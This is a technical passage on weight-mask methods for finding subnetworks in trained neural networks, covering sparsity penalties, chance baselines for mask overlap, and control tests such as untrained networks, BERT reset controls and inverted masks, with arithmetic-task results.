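The derivative is $\alpha$ for every weight, so the penalty pushes all logits down equally hard, however likely the mask is to keep the weight. The sum has no lower limit, and the logit of an unneeded weight keeps falling until training stops. In the arithmetic network, $\alpha$ is about $8 \times 10^{-7}$ ($10^{-4}$ divided by the batch size, normally 128). But a single matrix between two layers of 2,000 units has 4 million weights, and lowering all their logits by 1 reduces the loss by about 3.

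Louizos and colleagues penalize the expected number of non-zero gates. For the hard concrete distribution with its usual stretch, the probability that a gate is non-zero has a simple formula:

$$R = \lambda \sum_i q_i, \qquad q_i = \sigma(l_i + \tau \log 11)$$

The sparsity penalty's gradient with respect to a logit is $\lambda\, q_i(1-q_i)$, which shrinks as $q_i$ approaches 0 or 1. At a temperature of 2/3, the gradient peaks at $0.25\lambda$ for a logit of −1.6. It drops to $0.02\lambda$ at 2.197, where the gate is almost always open, and to $0.002\lambda$ at −8, where it is almost always closed.

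In continuous sparsification, Savarese and colleagues add up the soft mask values themselves:

$$R = \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta\, l_i)$$

The penalty's gradient with respect to a logit $l_i$ is $\lambda \beta\, m_i(1-m_i)$, where $m_i = \sigma(\beta l_i)$ is the mask value and $\beta$ is the steepness. For a logit of exactly zero, the gradient grows from $0.25\lambda$ at the start to $50\lambda$ at a steepness of 200. For logits further from zero, it fades as the mask's slope flattens, so late in training the penalty acts only on weights whose mask values are not yet close to 0 or 1. Savarese and colleagues trained the weights along with the mask, but *Break It Down* (2023) and *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) apply the same penalty to frozen networks to study their structure. The circuit-probing work starts all logits at zero, so every weight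 begins at half its value.

### When a weight stays in the mask

Under any of these penalties, a logit comes to rest where the pull of the task and the push of the penalty cancel:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial l_i} = 0$$

How useful a weight must be to stay depends on the penalty. Take a random binary mask that keeps the weight with probability $p = \sigma(l)$, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which removing the weight raises the expected loss. The task then pulls the logit up with strength $p(1-p)\Delta$, and under the sum-of-logits penalty the balance is

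$$p(1-p)\,\Delta = \alpha$$

Since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 1/4, a weight with $\Delta$ below $4\alpha$ has no equilibrium, and its logit falls throughout training. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a weight with $\Delta = 0.03$ drops out, while one with $\Delta = 0.2$ settles at a keep probability of about 0.95. The second weight also has an unstable equilibrium at about 0.05. If noise or poor initialization puts its probability below that point, its logit keeps falling even though the weight is useful for the subtask, which is a good reason to start at 0.9.

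Penalizing the expected number of kept weights gives a simpler rule if the gates are strictly binary. The penalty then pushes the logit down with strength $\lambda p(1-p)$. The loss gradient contains the same factor $p(1-p)$, so the factor cancels, and the logit rises if $\Delta > \lambda$ and falls if $\Delta < \lambda$. Hard concrete gates can take fractional values, so they don't have a single threshold at $\lambda$. If the loss changes in proportion to the gate value, a gate that is almost always open starts to close only when $\Delta$ is below about $0.15\lambda$, and one that is almost always closed starts to reopen only when $\Delta$ is above about $3.7\lambda$. Between these values, the outcome depends on the logit's initial value.

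In continuous sparsification the factor $\beta m(1-m)$ cancels in the same way, so the penalty balances the loss gradient when $-\partial L/\partial m_i = \lambda$. This condition depends on the slope of the loss at the current mask value, which can differ a lot from the increase in loss from removing the weight altogether.

All these conditions treat a weight's usefulness as fixed, but it depends on which other weights are present. If the network has two redundant copies of a mechanism, $\Delta$ is close to zero for either copy until the other is removed. The threshold of $4\alpha$ is also only approximate in practice, because the straight-through estimator distorts the task gradient.

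### Choosing the strength

Csordás and colleagues tune the penalty by training a mask on the full task, addition and multiplication together. They raise $\alpha$ until accuracy starts to fall, then lower $\alpha$ slightly until accuracy is adequate again, for example above 95% of the original. They then use the same value for the subtask masks. Tuning on the full task is sensible because the right result is roughly known. A mask for everything the network does should reduce its accuracy very little. Csordás and colleagues consider the learning rate and the number of training steps less critical, but still worth tuning.

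The rule probably errs toward keeping too many weights. If half the examples are additions, a weight that only addition uses affects the full-task loss half as much as the addition loss. So if a penalty is just weak enough to keep this weight on the full task, it could be about twice as strong when the mask trains on additions alone and still keep the weight.

Csordás and colleagues report that the method is not very sensitive to the exact value of $\alpha$ and that a value transfers well between networks of different sizes. It transfers much less well between problems. Their coefficients, multiplied by the batch size, range from $10^{-6}$ for solving linear equations in written form to $10^{-3}$ for a Transformer on the SCAN commands.

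Part of the insensitivity may come from the Adam optimizer. If the subtask never uses a weight, the gradient of that weight's mask logit is exactly $\alpha$ at every step. Adam's rescaling cancels this constant, so the logit falls by the learning rate at each step, regardless of $\alpha$. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Csordás and colleagues used for the arithmetic masks, such a logit falls from 2.197 to zero in about 220 of the 20,000 steps. The coefficient matters for weights with small or noisy task gradients, which are also the hardest to classify.

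Cao and colleagues keep the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it linearly over the next half, and hold it at its maximum for the last quarter. They say only that this improves the search, but a likely reason is that they train a new output layer together with the mask. Early on, that layer's outputs are close to random and give little information about which of BERT's weights matter. A penalty at full strength from the start could close gates that the trained layer would use.

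They also average the penalty over the weights instead of summing it, so with a coefficient of 1, keeping the whole network adds at most 1 to the loss. They use a maximum coefficient of 1 in their accuracy comparisons. To see where in BERT each task's subnetwork lies, they wanted the sparsest possible masks, so they used the largest of 1, 5, 25 and 125 that kept accuracy within 10% of a fully fine-tuned model. If both rules started from the same reference, this one would allow a larger loss of accuracy than the 95% rule, which generally gives a sparser mask. The coefficients are not comparable across papers, since Louizos and colleagues divide by the number of training examples and Csordás and colleagues by the batch size.

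### Penalties in large networks

*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared the hard concrete penalty with other ways of making networks sparse during training, in over 4,000 experiments. On a Transformer that translates English into German, the penalty was competitive at low and medium sparsity, but deleting the smallest weights worked better at high sparsity. In hundreds of experiments with the penalty on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, every network either kept full accuracy without becoming sparse or became sparse and did about as well as guessing.

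They point to a difference between training and testing. If a gate closes in 10% of random draws, its weight is missing a tenth of the time in training, but the fixed gate used at test time keeps it. When they trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with more feature maps per layer, on CIFAR-10, it had the expected sparsity in training but none at test time. Savarese and colleagues cited the ResNet-50 failure as an argument against random masks in general.

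Later work found more specific causes. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, got the same gates to work on residual networks by raising the gates' learning rate and preventing weight decay from affecting the gates. Weight decay normally penalizes the squared size of the weights. In the version that Louizos and colleagues combine with gates, the term for each weight is $q_i w_i^2$, which training can reduce by shrinking the weight or closing the gate. The larger the weight, the more this term adds to the pressure to close its gate.

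With both changes, and a target density instead of a fixed penalty, ResNet-50 had an error of 25.53% with about 71% of the gates open, 27.51% with 50% and 29.65% with 30%. The full network's error was 23.90%. These gates controlled whole feature maps, whereas Gale and colleagues had masked single weights. Gallego-Posada and colleagues also report good results with gates on single weights, but only on the smaller MNIST and TinyImageNet datasets, so they have no direct counterexample to the failure of single-weight gates on ImageNet.

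The weight-decay problem does not arise when the masked network is frozen, because its weights are not being trained. The learning rate still matters. A mask may stay dense because its logits moved too slowly, so a dense mask does not by itself show that the function is spread over the whole network.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues also found the density hard to control. On a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet, the penalized networks kept over 80% of their gates across several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$, and then the density suddenly dropped below 40%. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe trying to reach a density of 50% by trial and error. Two training runs gave 25% and 85%, and it took five more to get within a percentage point of the target.

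They also use a small example to show that some targets may be unreachable with any coefficient. Let the loss be $\cos x$ and the quantity to limit be $\sin x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The minimum of $\cos x + c \sin x$ is at $\pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1 and at 0 for every $c$ above 1. No $c$ puts the minimum in between, and this jump resembles the sudden drop in density.

The alternative is to choose a target density $\varepsilon$ and let the coefficient adjust itself. After each step, with $d$ the current density and $\eta$ a step size,

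$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The penalty coefficient grows while the mask is too dense and shrinks once it is sparse enough. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset the coefficient to zero as soon as the network meets the sparsity target, because its accumulated value would otherwise make the network sparser than intended. This method reaches the target in one run.

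Masks of equal size are easier to compare, but fixing the density hides differences in subnetwork size, which are part of what the researcher wants to find out. If addition and multiplication were forced to the same density, either the addition mask would include weights it doesn't need or the multiplication mask would leave out weights it does. Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints only where a requirement is not negotiable, and accept that penalties may suit softer preferences. A fixed penalty therefore seems the better choice for finding how many weights a function needs. A second run with a density constraint can then help check whether a difference in overlap comes from density alone.

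### How density drives overlap

Density matters so much because two unrelated masks overlap more the denser they are. If mask A keeps a share $a$ of the weights and mask B independently keeps a share $b$, they have a share $ab$ in common on average, and at least one of them keeps $a + b - ab$. In a large network the IoU is therefore close to

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

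Two independent random masks of equal density $d$ have an expected IoU of approximately $d/(2-d)$. The greatest possible IoU between two masks is the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger, reached when the larger mask contains the smaller.

| Density of A | Density of B | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | IoMin by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 10% |
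| 50% | 50% | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| 5% | 19% | 4% | 26% | 19% |
| 25% | 95% | 25% | 26% | 95% |

The densities are made up, but in the last two rows B is 3.8 times the size of A, the same ratio as between the multiplication and addition subnetworks in the arithmetic network. An IoU of 25% would be close to the maximum in the fourth row, but in the fifth it would not be evidence of overlap beyond chance. The chance level of IoMin in the fifth row is 95%.

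A single baseline for the whole network can also mislead, because density varies between layers. For example, a network might have 1,000 weights in the output layer and 99,000 elsewhere. If two masks independently keep a random half of the output layer and a random 1% of the rest, they share about 260 weights, an IoU of 9.6%. The expected IoU based on the overall density of 1.5% is only 0.75%, so the overlap looks 13 times higher than chance although the masks are unrelated within every layer. Csordás and colleagues plot the shared weights layer by layer and find more sharing in the input and output layers of the arithmetic network than in the middle. Interpreting that pattern also requires the density of each layer.

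A weak penalty raises the measured overlap through the same arithmetic. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and addition needs 50 of them while multiplication needs a different 50. If each mask also keeps a random tenth of the weights its task doesn't need, the IoU is 7% instead of zero. If it keeps a random half of them, the IoU is 35%. The error is larger when both masks keep the same unneeded weights, which is likely if some logits are slow to move in every run. Csordás and colleagues warn that too low an $\alpha$ can give the false impression that subtasks share more weights than they do, or that the network has no separate subnetworks.

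### Penalty strength and network size

Csordás and colleagues measured the total sharing between addition and multiplication over a range of penalty strengths. They used two five-layer networks, one with 800 units per layer and one with 2,000, and averaged the results over ten random seeds at each strength. Sharing did not depend much on the exact strength in either network, and the same value worked for both. This suggests that small tuning errors have little effect on measured sharing. However, the test covers only one pair of subtasks, and sharing could still be overestimated across the whole range if the same unneeded weights survive throughout.

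The size of the network had a clearer effect. They compared a small network with hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 units with five-layer networks of 800, 2,000 and 4,000 units per layer. Although the small network can already solve the task, the share of addition's weights that multiplication also used changed as the network grew. They add that networks too small for their task tend to share more weights, and recommend using a sufficiently large network to avoid wrong conclusions about why weights are shared. A network that is too small may have to use the same weights for two functions that a larger one would keep separate.

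Density probably explains part of the effect. A matrix between two layers of 800 units has 640,000 weights, and one between two layers of 4,000 units has 16 million. If a subtask needed 64,000 weights in both, its density would fall from 10% to 0.4%, and the overlap expected by chance would fall with it. The larger network could then show lower overlap even if its functions were no better separated. Comparisons of sharing between networks of different sizes therefore need a separate chance baseline for each network.

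These problems are another reason to prefer changes in accuracy to raw overlap, as Csordás and colleagues do. Accuracy has clear reference points, since the unmasked network is almost always right and guessing a two-digit result succeeds 1% of the time. When overlap is the only measure available, they advise drawing conclusions only if it is far from some reference value. For example, they expected the network to reuse all its weights across a series of image tasks, but found that less than 20% were shared.

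The penalty also affects accuracy under the inverted mask. In the example with 1,000 weights, an addition mask that keeps a tenth of the weights addition doesn't need includes 5 of the 50 that multiplication needs, and the inverted mask removes those 5. With the weaker penalty, it removes 25 of them, and multiplication will probably fail even though the two subnetworks are disjoint. Reports of accuracy under an inverted mask should therefore include the original mask's density. A useful comparison is to remove the same number of randomly chosen weights from each layer. If that damages multiplication just as much, the failure provides little evidence about what addition and multiplication share.

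## Control tests of whether a mask finds a function or creates one

A successful mask shows that some subset of the weights can do the subtask, but the search might have built that function out of weights that previously did something else. This worry is more serious the more a mask can achieve on weights that contain nothing useful to begin with.

### Masks on untrained networks

After Zhou and colleagues got useful performance from random weights, Ramanujan and colleagues (2019) introduced the edge-popup method in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* The method freezes random weights, gives each one a trainable score, and keeps a fixed share of the weights in each layer, choosing those with the largest scores. Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that perform well without training the weights, and later theoretical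 work proved it.

In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such subnetworks can get. Their main test network has three hidden layers of 256 units and sorts small pictures of clothing into ten classes. With half of the random weights removed, edge-popup reached 84.0% accuracy on new pictures, compared with 84.5% from training the weights of the full network. Random masks of the same density got 11.3%, about chance, so the success came from choosing the right weights. With 90% removed, edge-popup still reached 77.7%.

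This is less surprising given how much information a mask can hold. It has one bit for each of the network's weights, or about 334,000 bits, while the correct labels of the 5,000 training pictures amount to fewer than 17,000 bits. The mask therefore has ample room to encode the labels. It did more than memorize them, though, because memorized labels would not help the network classify new pictures.

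Masks fall further short of trained networks on harder tasks. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Christopherson and colleagues got 46.7% accuracy from an untrained convolutional network with 84% of its weights removed, and 57.4% from edge-popup when they allowed a much denser mask. A trained classifier can exceed 90% on this dataset, although it is usually trained on ten times as many images as these masks were.

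A random network probably also contains many good masks. In an appendix of speculative extensions, Christopherson and colleagues conjecture that wide random networks contain a very large number of subnetworks that approximate a given function, at virtually every density. They did not count these subnetworks, but their results also suggest that there are many. Starting from the same random weights, they found masks with 84.1%, 83.8% and 82.7% accuracy after removing 48%, 68% and 81% of the weights. These masks must be different because they keep different numbers of weights, though they may not make the same mistakes despite their similar accuracy. In networks small enough to try every possible mask, their search usually came close to the best one and sometimes settled on another that was slightly worse.

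Some masks compute the same function because they differ only in weights that have no effect. If a mask removes all of a unit's outgoing weights, the incoming ones no longer matter, so a unit with 100 incoming weights gives $2^{100}$ equivalent masks. A sparsity penalty favours the mask that drops all 100, but when two working subnetworks are the same size, it doesn't favour the one the network used.

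Csordás and colleagues knew of the earlier results on random networks and gave three reasons to expect less invention in their own masks:

- Training has tuned a trained network's subnetworks to its task, which probably leaves fewer that do something radically different.
- They trained each mask on part of the original data, where the best way to high accuracy is to select the subnetwork that already does the job.
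- Masks on random networks do worse as the task gets harder.

Only the third of these is hard to dispute, and it helps least with simple arithmetic.

Mallya and colleagues used masks to give a trained classifier new tasks, so a mask can build something new even in a trained network. The argument about the training data leaves out the sparsity penalty, which favors small subnetworks whether or not the network used them. If removing the right weights turned a small part of the network into an adder, mask training could select that adder over a larger one the network actually used. A mask also has enough capacity to do this, since the full table for addition modulo 100 has 10,000 entries of less than 7 bits each, or about 66,000 bits, while a mask over a single layer of 2,000 by 2,000 weights has 4 million.

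The most direct control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, as some work on composite rules does. If the mask fails there but succeeds on the trained network, training must have contributed something the search could not. The untrained copy needs its own tuning, because a poorly chosen density can make it look as if masks can do almost nothing with random weights. Across the densities that Christopherson and colleagues tried on the clothing pictures, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%.

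### Repeating the search

Csordás and colleagues ran all their own checks on trained networks. In the simplest check, they trained the same mask twice. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and picked ten random pairs of classes for each, such as cats and ships. For every pair, they trained two masks, which differed in the random mask samples and the order of the data. They chose pairs because a subtask with two classes needs few weights, and sparse masks may be less stable.

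The mean IoU over the 100 comparisons was 93.26%, with a standard deviation of 0.96 points. For two masks of equal size, this means that each shares about 96.5% of its weights with the other. Unrelated masks would overlap this much only if both kept about 96.5% of the network, and the pairs were chosen to avoid such dense masks.

This rules out the possibility that the masks are mostly accidents of sampling. The masks could still be creating the function, because both searches start from the same frozen weights, with the same keep probability of 0.9 and the same penalty. If one particular shortcut is easy to build from those weights, both searches may build it. Running the same test on untrained networks would help check this. If repeated masks agreed much less on random weights, that would suggest the search on the trained network had found something training put there.

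The test also used networks in which redundancy was relatively unlikely. Csordás and colleagues trained them without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages a network to form interchangeable subnetworks. They point out that when a network contains several of these, different runs will select different ones, and the IoU will fall even if the method works perfectly. The 93% figure therefore doesn't show how stable masks are in a heavily redundant network.

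### Planting a shared function

A second check tests whether the method can detect shared weights. Csordás and colleagues often report little sharing, which could mean that networks duplicate functions or that the masks miss shared weights. They trained a feedforward network to do two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each. They then copied the input and output weights of one addition over those of the other. After this, the hidden layers received the same signals whether a pair of numbers was entered as $a$ and $b$ or as $c$ and $d$, so the same hidden weights had to do both additions.

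The masks for the two additions now shared almost all their weights in the hidden layers. The first and last layers still had no shared weights, as expected, because the copies sit at different positions in the network. The low overlap in the unedited network therefore isn't due to a general inability to detect sharing.

The result also makes redundancy a poor explanation for the low overlap before the edit. If the hidden layers contained many equally good adders and each search chose one at random, the two masks would have differed in the edited network too, but they agreed there.

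But this was an easy case. After the edit, the problem is the same for the hidden layers in both searches, apart from random noise, so in those layers the test is close to training one mask twice. Real sharing could be harder to detect, because two functions might use the same weights with differently encoded inputs, or share half of a mechanism. The test doesn't show how the masks would behave in those cases. It also doesn't show that the original network used the adder that both masks selected.

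Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme Sparsity Gives Rise to Functional Specialization*, build networks from two densely connected parts and vary the number of connections between them. They measure specialization with weight masks and with two other measures, one based on retraining and one on correlations. The three measures broadly agree, and they show clear specialization only when very few connections join the parts. This agreement is reassuring because the other two measures don't depend on a search for a mask. However, the experimenters know only how separate the wiring is, and separate wiring turned out not to guarantee separate functions, so they can't use the wiring to check how specialized the parts really are.

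### Masking half the network

The third check by Csordás and colleagues tests most directly whether a mask creates a function. They trained masks as usual, then applied them to only about half of the network's layers, either the early ones or the late ones, and left the rest unmasked.

This test combines the masked early layers with the unmasked later layers, which were trained on the original network's intermediate representations. If the mask had turned the early layers into a new kind of adder, they would probably represent their intermediate results in a new way, and the later layers could make little use of them. If the combination still works, the masked layers must produce something close to the original representations.

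They tried this on a Transformer trained on SCAN, a feedforward network trained on addition and multiplication, several networks trained on double addition, and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In nearly every case accuracy dropped only a little. The exception was a large feedforward network trained on double addition, with four layers of 2,000 units. Its accuracy dropped much more when they masked its early layers, though it stayed well above the chance level of 1 in 10,000. A smaller version with 800 units per layer behaved like the other networks.

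Csordás and colleagues speculate that the large network combines several parallel pathways. A mask on only the early layers would cut off the start of some pathways but leave their later parts, which would then feed wrong values into the output. A mask on all layers can also remove the later weights that depend on the missing inputs. Parallel pathways would also explain why masking early layers generally hurt a network more than masking late ones, and they fit the signs of redundancy the team saw when they inverted masks on double addition.

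Even if a mask does well on these tests, it could still have changed the computation. It could change how the early layers compute an intermediate result without changing the result itself, so the later layers would work as before. It could also drop one of several pathways that the network had used together. The double-addition test is also limited because its masks were probably trained on both additions together, since a chance level of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to guessing two two-digit sums at once. A mask for a single addition removes more and has more opportunity to change the computation.

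### BERT with and without its training

Cao and colleagues ran the untrained-network control on BERT and compared masks with an older technique, probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to test whether it carries certain information, such as a word's part of speech. As with masks, the usual objection is that the probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has already learned.

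They used three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on; dependency parsing, which identifies which word each word depends on, and in what grammatical role; and named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organizations. For each task, they trained a mask over BERT's neurons together with a new output layer. Separately, they trained a probe with one hidden layer on the complete, frozen network. They also fine-tuned all of BERT's weights for reference.

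They then repeated everything on two damaged versions of BERT. In one, they reset the encoder, the stack of layers that combines information from different words, to random weights, but kept the trained word embeddings. In the other, they reset the embeddings too. The scores are percentages, on the standard measure for each task:

| Task | Version of BERT | Mask | Probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
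| Part-of-speech tagging | Pretrained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Everything reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Pretrained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Everything reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entity recognition | Pretrained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
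| | Everything reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

Parsing gives the clearest evidence that masks find a function rather than create one. The mask's parsing score falls by 32.6 points when the encoder's trained weights are reset to random values, so the mask search couldn't build a comparable parser from random layers. Fine-tuning the reset encoder reached 79.10, so better parsing was possible, but the mask wasn't flexible enough to achieve it.

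In tagging, by contrast, a mask on the reset encoder still scores 87.53, 5.9 points below the 93.39 it reaches on the pretrained network. This reset keeps the word embeddings, and most words usually have the same part of speech, so a tagger can get far without looking at the surrounding words. Fine-tuning the reset encoder does no better. Most of the 93.39 therefore requires no trained encoder, though without this control it would look like strong evidence of a tagging subnetwork in BERT's encoder. When the embeddings are reset too, the mask still scores 71.53, probably because each word keeps a distinct random vector that the new output layer can learn from.

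Cao and colleagues conclude that masks are better than probes at finding what a network has learned and worse at learning tasks on their own. The first claim holds for all three tasks. The second depends mainly on named entity recognition with everything reset, where the mask scores 30.83 and the probe 53.25. With only the encoder reset, the two score within about a point of each other on every task, and on tagging the mask scores higher than the probe in both reset networks.

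The strength of the penalty also affects the comparison. At 125 times the standard strength, the gap between the pretrained and reset encoders on parsing shrinks from 32.6 points to 20.8. On tagging, the reset encoder overtakes the pretrained one, 86.10 to 84.86. A control run at a single penalty strength can therefore exaggerate or hide what training contributed.

### Counting the bits in a mask

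Cao and colleagues also compare how much information masks and probes can hold. A mask holds one bit per entry. A probe's parameters are real numbers, so its capacity depends on their precision, and they allow 1 to 32 bits for each parameter. Their usual mask has one entry for each of 768 neurons in each of 72 matrices, or 55,296 bits. The full probe has about 1.18 million parameters in its two main matrices, so it can hold 21 times as much even at 1 bit per parameter, which is unrealistically low.

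They varied the complexity of each method, measured in bits, by making several weights share a mask entry and by restricting the rank of the probe's hidden layer, which reduces its parameter count. Masks scored higher at every level of complexity, even on the assumption most favourable to the probe. On tagging and parsing, even the 72-bit mask, which has one entry per matrix, stayed accurate, while the probe's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits.

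Seventy-two yes-or-no choices can't specify a parser, so nearly all of the parser must come from somewhere else. The source could be BERT's weights or the new output layer, which the bit count leaves out. The reset encoder helps separate the two, since it also gets a newly trained output layer and still parses badly. The argument from bits also weakens as masks get finer. A mask over BERT's individual weights has 42 million entries, and the results on reset networks above come from neuron masks, so they don't show how much such a fine mask could create.

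### Where the subnetworks lie

The location of the kept weights provides evidence that accuracy alone can't. Cao and colleagues counted the attention weights that their sparsest working masks kept in each layer. In pretrained BERT, the subnetworks were concentrated in particular layers, with tagging lowest, then parsing, then named entity recognition. In the network with a reset encoder, they were spread evenly over the layers.

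If the search were biased toward certain layers, perhaps because gradients are larger there, the random encoder should have shown the same bias. The order also matches what Tenney and colleagues found earlier by training classifiers on each layer, without masks. The comparison with the random encoder is especially useful for tagging, where the two encoders give similar accuracy but the masks select weights in different patterns, so the masks do depend on something learned in training. However, this evidence is about whole layers and does little to show whether the mask picked the right weights within a layer.

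### Inverted masks and removals of equal size

An inverted mask tests whether the network needed the subnetwork, but setting weights to zero can damage any function. Suppose a unit computes $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and someone removes each of its incoming weights with probability $f$. The new total has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,y \qquad \text{and variance } f(1-f)\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$$

Removing a fraction $f = 0.1$ of the weights in each of five layers shrinks the signal to roughly $0.9^5$, or 59%, of its normal strength, if the units pass it on proportionally. Any biases stay the same size, so they have more relative influence, and each layer adds its own noise. These effects don't depend on what the removed weights did.

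The inverted mask needs to be compared with several random removals, each taking as many weights from each layer as the inverted mask does. Suppose inverting the addition mask reduces addition accuracy to 10%. If the random removals leave it at 95%, addition depends far more on the weights the mask selected than on typical weights. If they also reduce it to 10%, the result is no evidence that addition depends especially on the selected weights.

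Removing a random set of weights could be a much milder intervention than removing the same number of weights from the subnetwork, because trained masks probably favour large weights, which contribute more to each sum. Matching the sizes of the removed weights as well would make the test stricter. The random draws will also include some of the subnetwork's own weights, about 5% of them if the mask keeps 5% of the layer. Drawing only from weights outside the subnetwork avoids this.

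Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, provide a good illustration of how little a failed inverse can reveal. They look for the part of a language model that produces its answer to a single question. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and feedforward blocks, not of weights. They also don't set anything to zero: a removed connection carries the signal it would have carried for a corrupted version of the question. They score a circuit by

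$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

where $L$ measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer. If the model's preference is 4 on the real question and 0 on the corrupted one, a circuit with a preference of 3 scores 0.75. One with a preference of 6 scores 0.5, because overshooting also counts as a deviation.

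On multiple-choice exam questions, the standard method for choosing connections needed about 200,000 of the 386,713 connections in a small Llama model to score 0.6. Wu and Barez got the same score with 5,000 by also running the method on nine paraphrases of the question and keeping the best of the ten resulting circuits. But when they removed a circuit and ran the rest of the model, the score was low whichever method had chosen the circuit. On the exam questions, it was between 0.1 and 0.2, about the same as for randomly assembled circuits.

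They interpret the low scores as support for their circuits being necessary. This is partly reasonable, since each removed set probably contained something the model needed. But good and bad circuits got the same result on this test, so a low score for the complement can't show that a particular circuit is the right one.

A shared core could explain this. Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 connections each for one prompt in a simpler task, where GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name. All seven included the same 66 connections, so removing any one circuit would remove all 66. A weight mask can produce the same effect if it includes a few input or output weights that every task depends on.

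General damage seems a less likely explanation here. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits did better than the standard method at roughly 50,000 to 200,000 connections. Picking the best of ten overstates how well random circuits typically do, but the result still suggests that a model can lose around half of its connections at random and keep much of its answer. A direct comparison would remove random sets of connections of the same size as the circuits.

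Wu and Barez also ran an intervention that did distinguish good circuits from bad ones. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 Small strongly preferred a stereotypical pronoun, and compared the best and worst of ten circuits for each. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into more interpretable features, to find gender-related features in both circuits, then set those features to zero. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits (the model's raw output scores) for the best circuits and by 0.23 for the worst. The reductions per removed feature were 0.073 and 0.014, so the difference did not come from removing more features. The corresponding test for weight masks would compare the trained mask with another of the same density in every layer, such as one that selects the largest weights, and measure which mask's removal harms the subtask more and everything else less.

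## Networks trained on several known tasks

Csordás and colleagues tested specialization and reuse on arithmetic, where they could choose which functions a network had to learn. A network that gets both sums and products right must be able to add and multiply, but its answers don't show which weights it uses for each operation. In the first of their two main experiments, the network performs two different operations through the same input and output units, which encourages it to share weights. If the operations still end up on different weights, that is evidence of specialization. In the second, the network performs the same operation twice through separate units, which discourages sharing, so using the same weights both times is evidence of reuse.

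### Addition and multiplication through the same units

The network receives two numbers from 0 to 99. Each digit has ten input units, exactly one of which is on, and two more units indicate the operation, making 42 inputs in total. Twenty output units give the two digits of the answer. Csordás and colleagues used a five-layer feedforward network with 2,000 units per layer and an LSTM with 256 units, which receives the same input three times and outputs the answer at the last step. They chose large networks because multiplication modulo 100 seemed to need many weights in early trials.

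The masks confirmed this, with 3.8 times as many weights for multiplication as for addition. The arithmetic gives a likely reason. For the numbers $10a_1 + a_0$ and $10b_1 + b_0$, the tens digits of the sum and the product are

$$a_1 + b_1 + \lfloor (a_0+b_0)/10 \rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad a_1 b_0 + a_0 b_1 + \lfloor a_0 b_0 / 10 \rfloor$$

both modulo 10. The last digits affect the sum's tens digit only through a carry of 0 or 1. For the product, the network has to combine two products of digits with a carry between 0 and 8.

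In both architectures, the two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks have some bias towards giving different functions their own weights. They suggest that the sharing in the input and output layers may come from the mechanism that selects the operation. A simpler possible explanation is that both operations have to read and write the same digits.

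With the mask trained for addition, the feedforward network added even when the input called for multiplication, while the LSTM mostly gave answers that were neither the sum nor the product. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the LSTM's two operations are more intertwined than the feedforward network's.

This is partly a result of how the masks are trained. An addition mask is trained only on examples in which the multiplication unit is off. The weights attached to that unit can't affect the loss, so the penalty removes them, and the masked network later receives no signal that it should multiply. The feedforward network's addition subnetwork evidently works even when the addition unit is off, while the LSTM's seems to need it on.

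Csordás and colleagues then inverted the masks. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 1%.

| Network | Tested on | Addition mask | Addition weights removed | Multiplication mask | Multiplication weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition | 100 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| | multiplication | 0 | 69 | 100 | 17 |
| LSTM | addition | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | multiplication | 3 | 6 | 100 | 2 |

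The feedforward network scored 0% on multiplication, as would be expected if it always added. The sum and product of two numbers are equal modulo 100 for only 40 of the 10,000 possible pairs, or 0.4%.

In the feedforward network, 69% of products are still correct after removing the addition weights, so multiplication doesn't need most of them. Addition accuracy falls to 20% after removing the multiplication weights, which could mean that most of the weights essential to addition are also in the multiplication subnetwork. But the second removal takes out 3.8 times as many weights, and removing the same number at random might do similar damage. Csordás and colleagues take the table as evidence that the separation is limited.

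In the LSTM, removing either set of weights destroys both operations. This may be due to the network's size rather than its architecture, since the LSTM has only about 300,000 weights, compared with more than 12 million in the feedforward network, and smaller networks may have to share more weights between operations.

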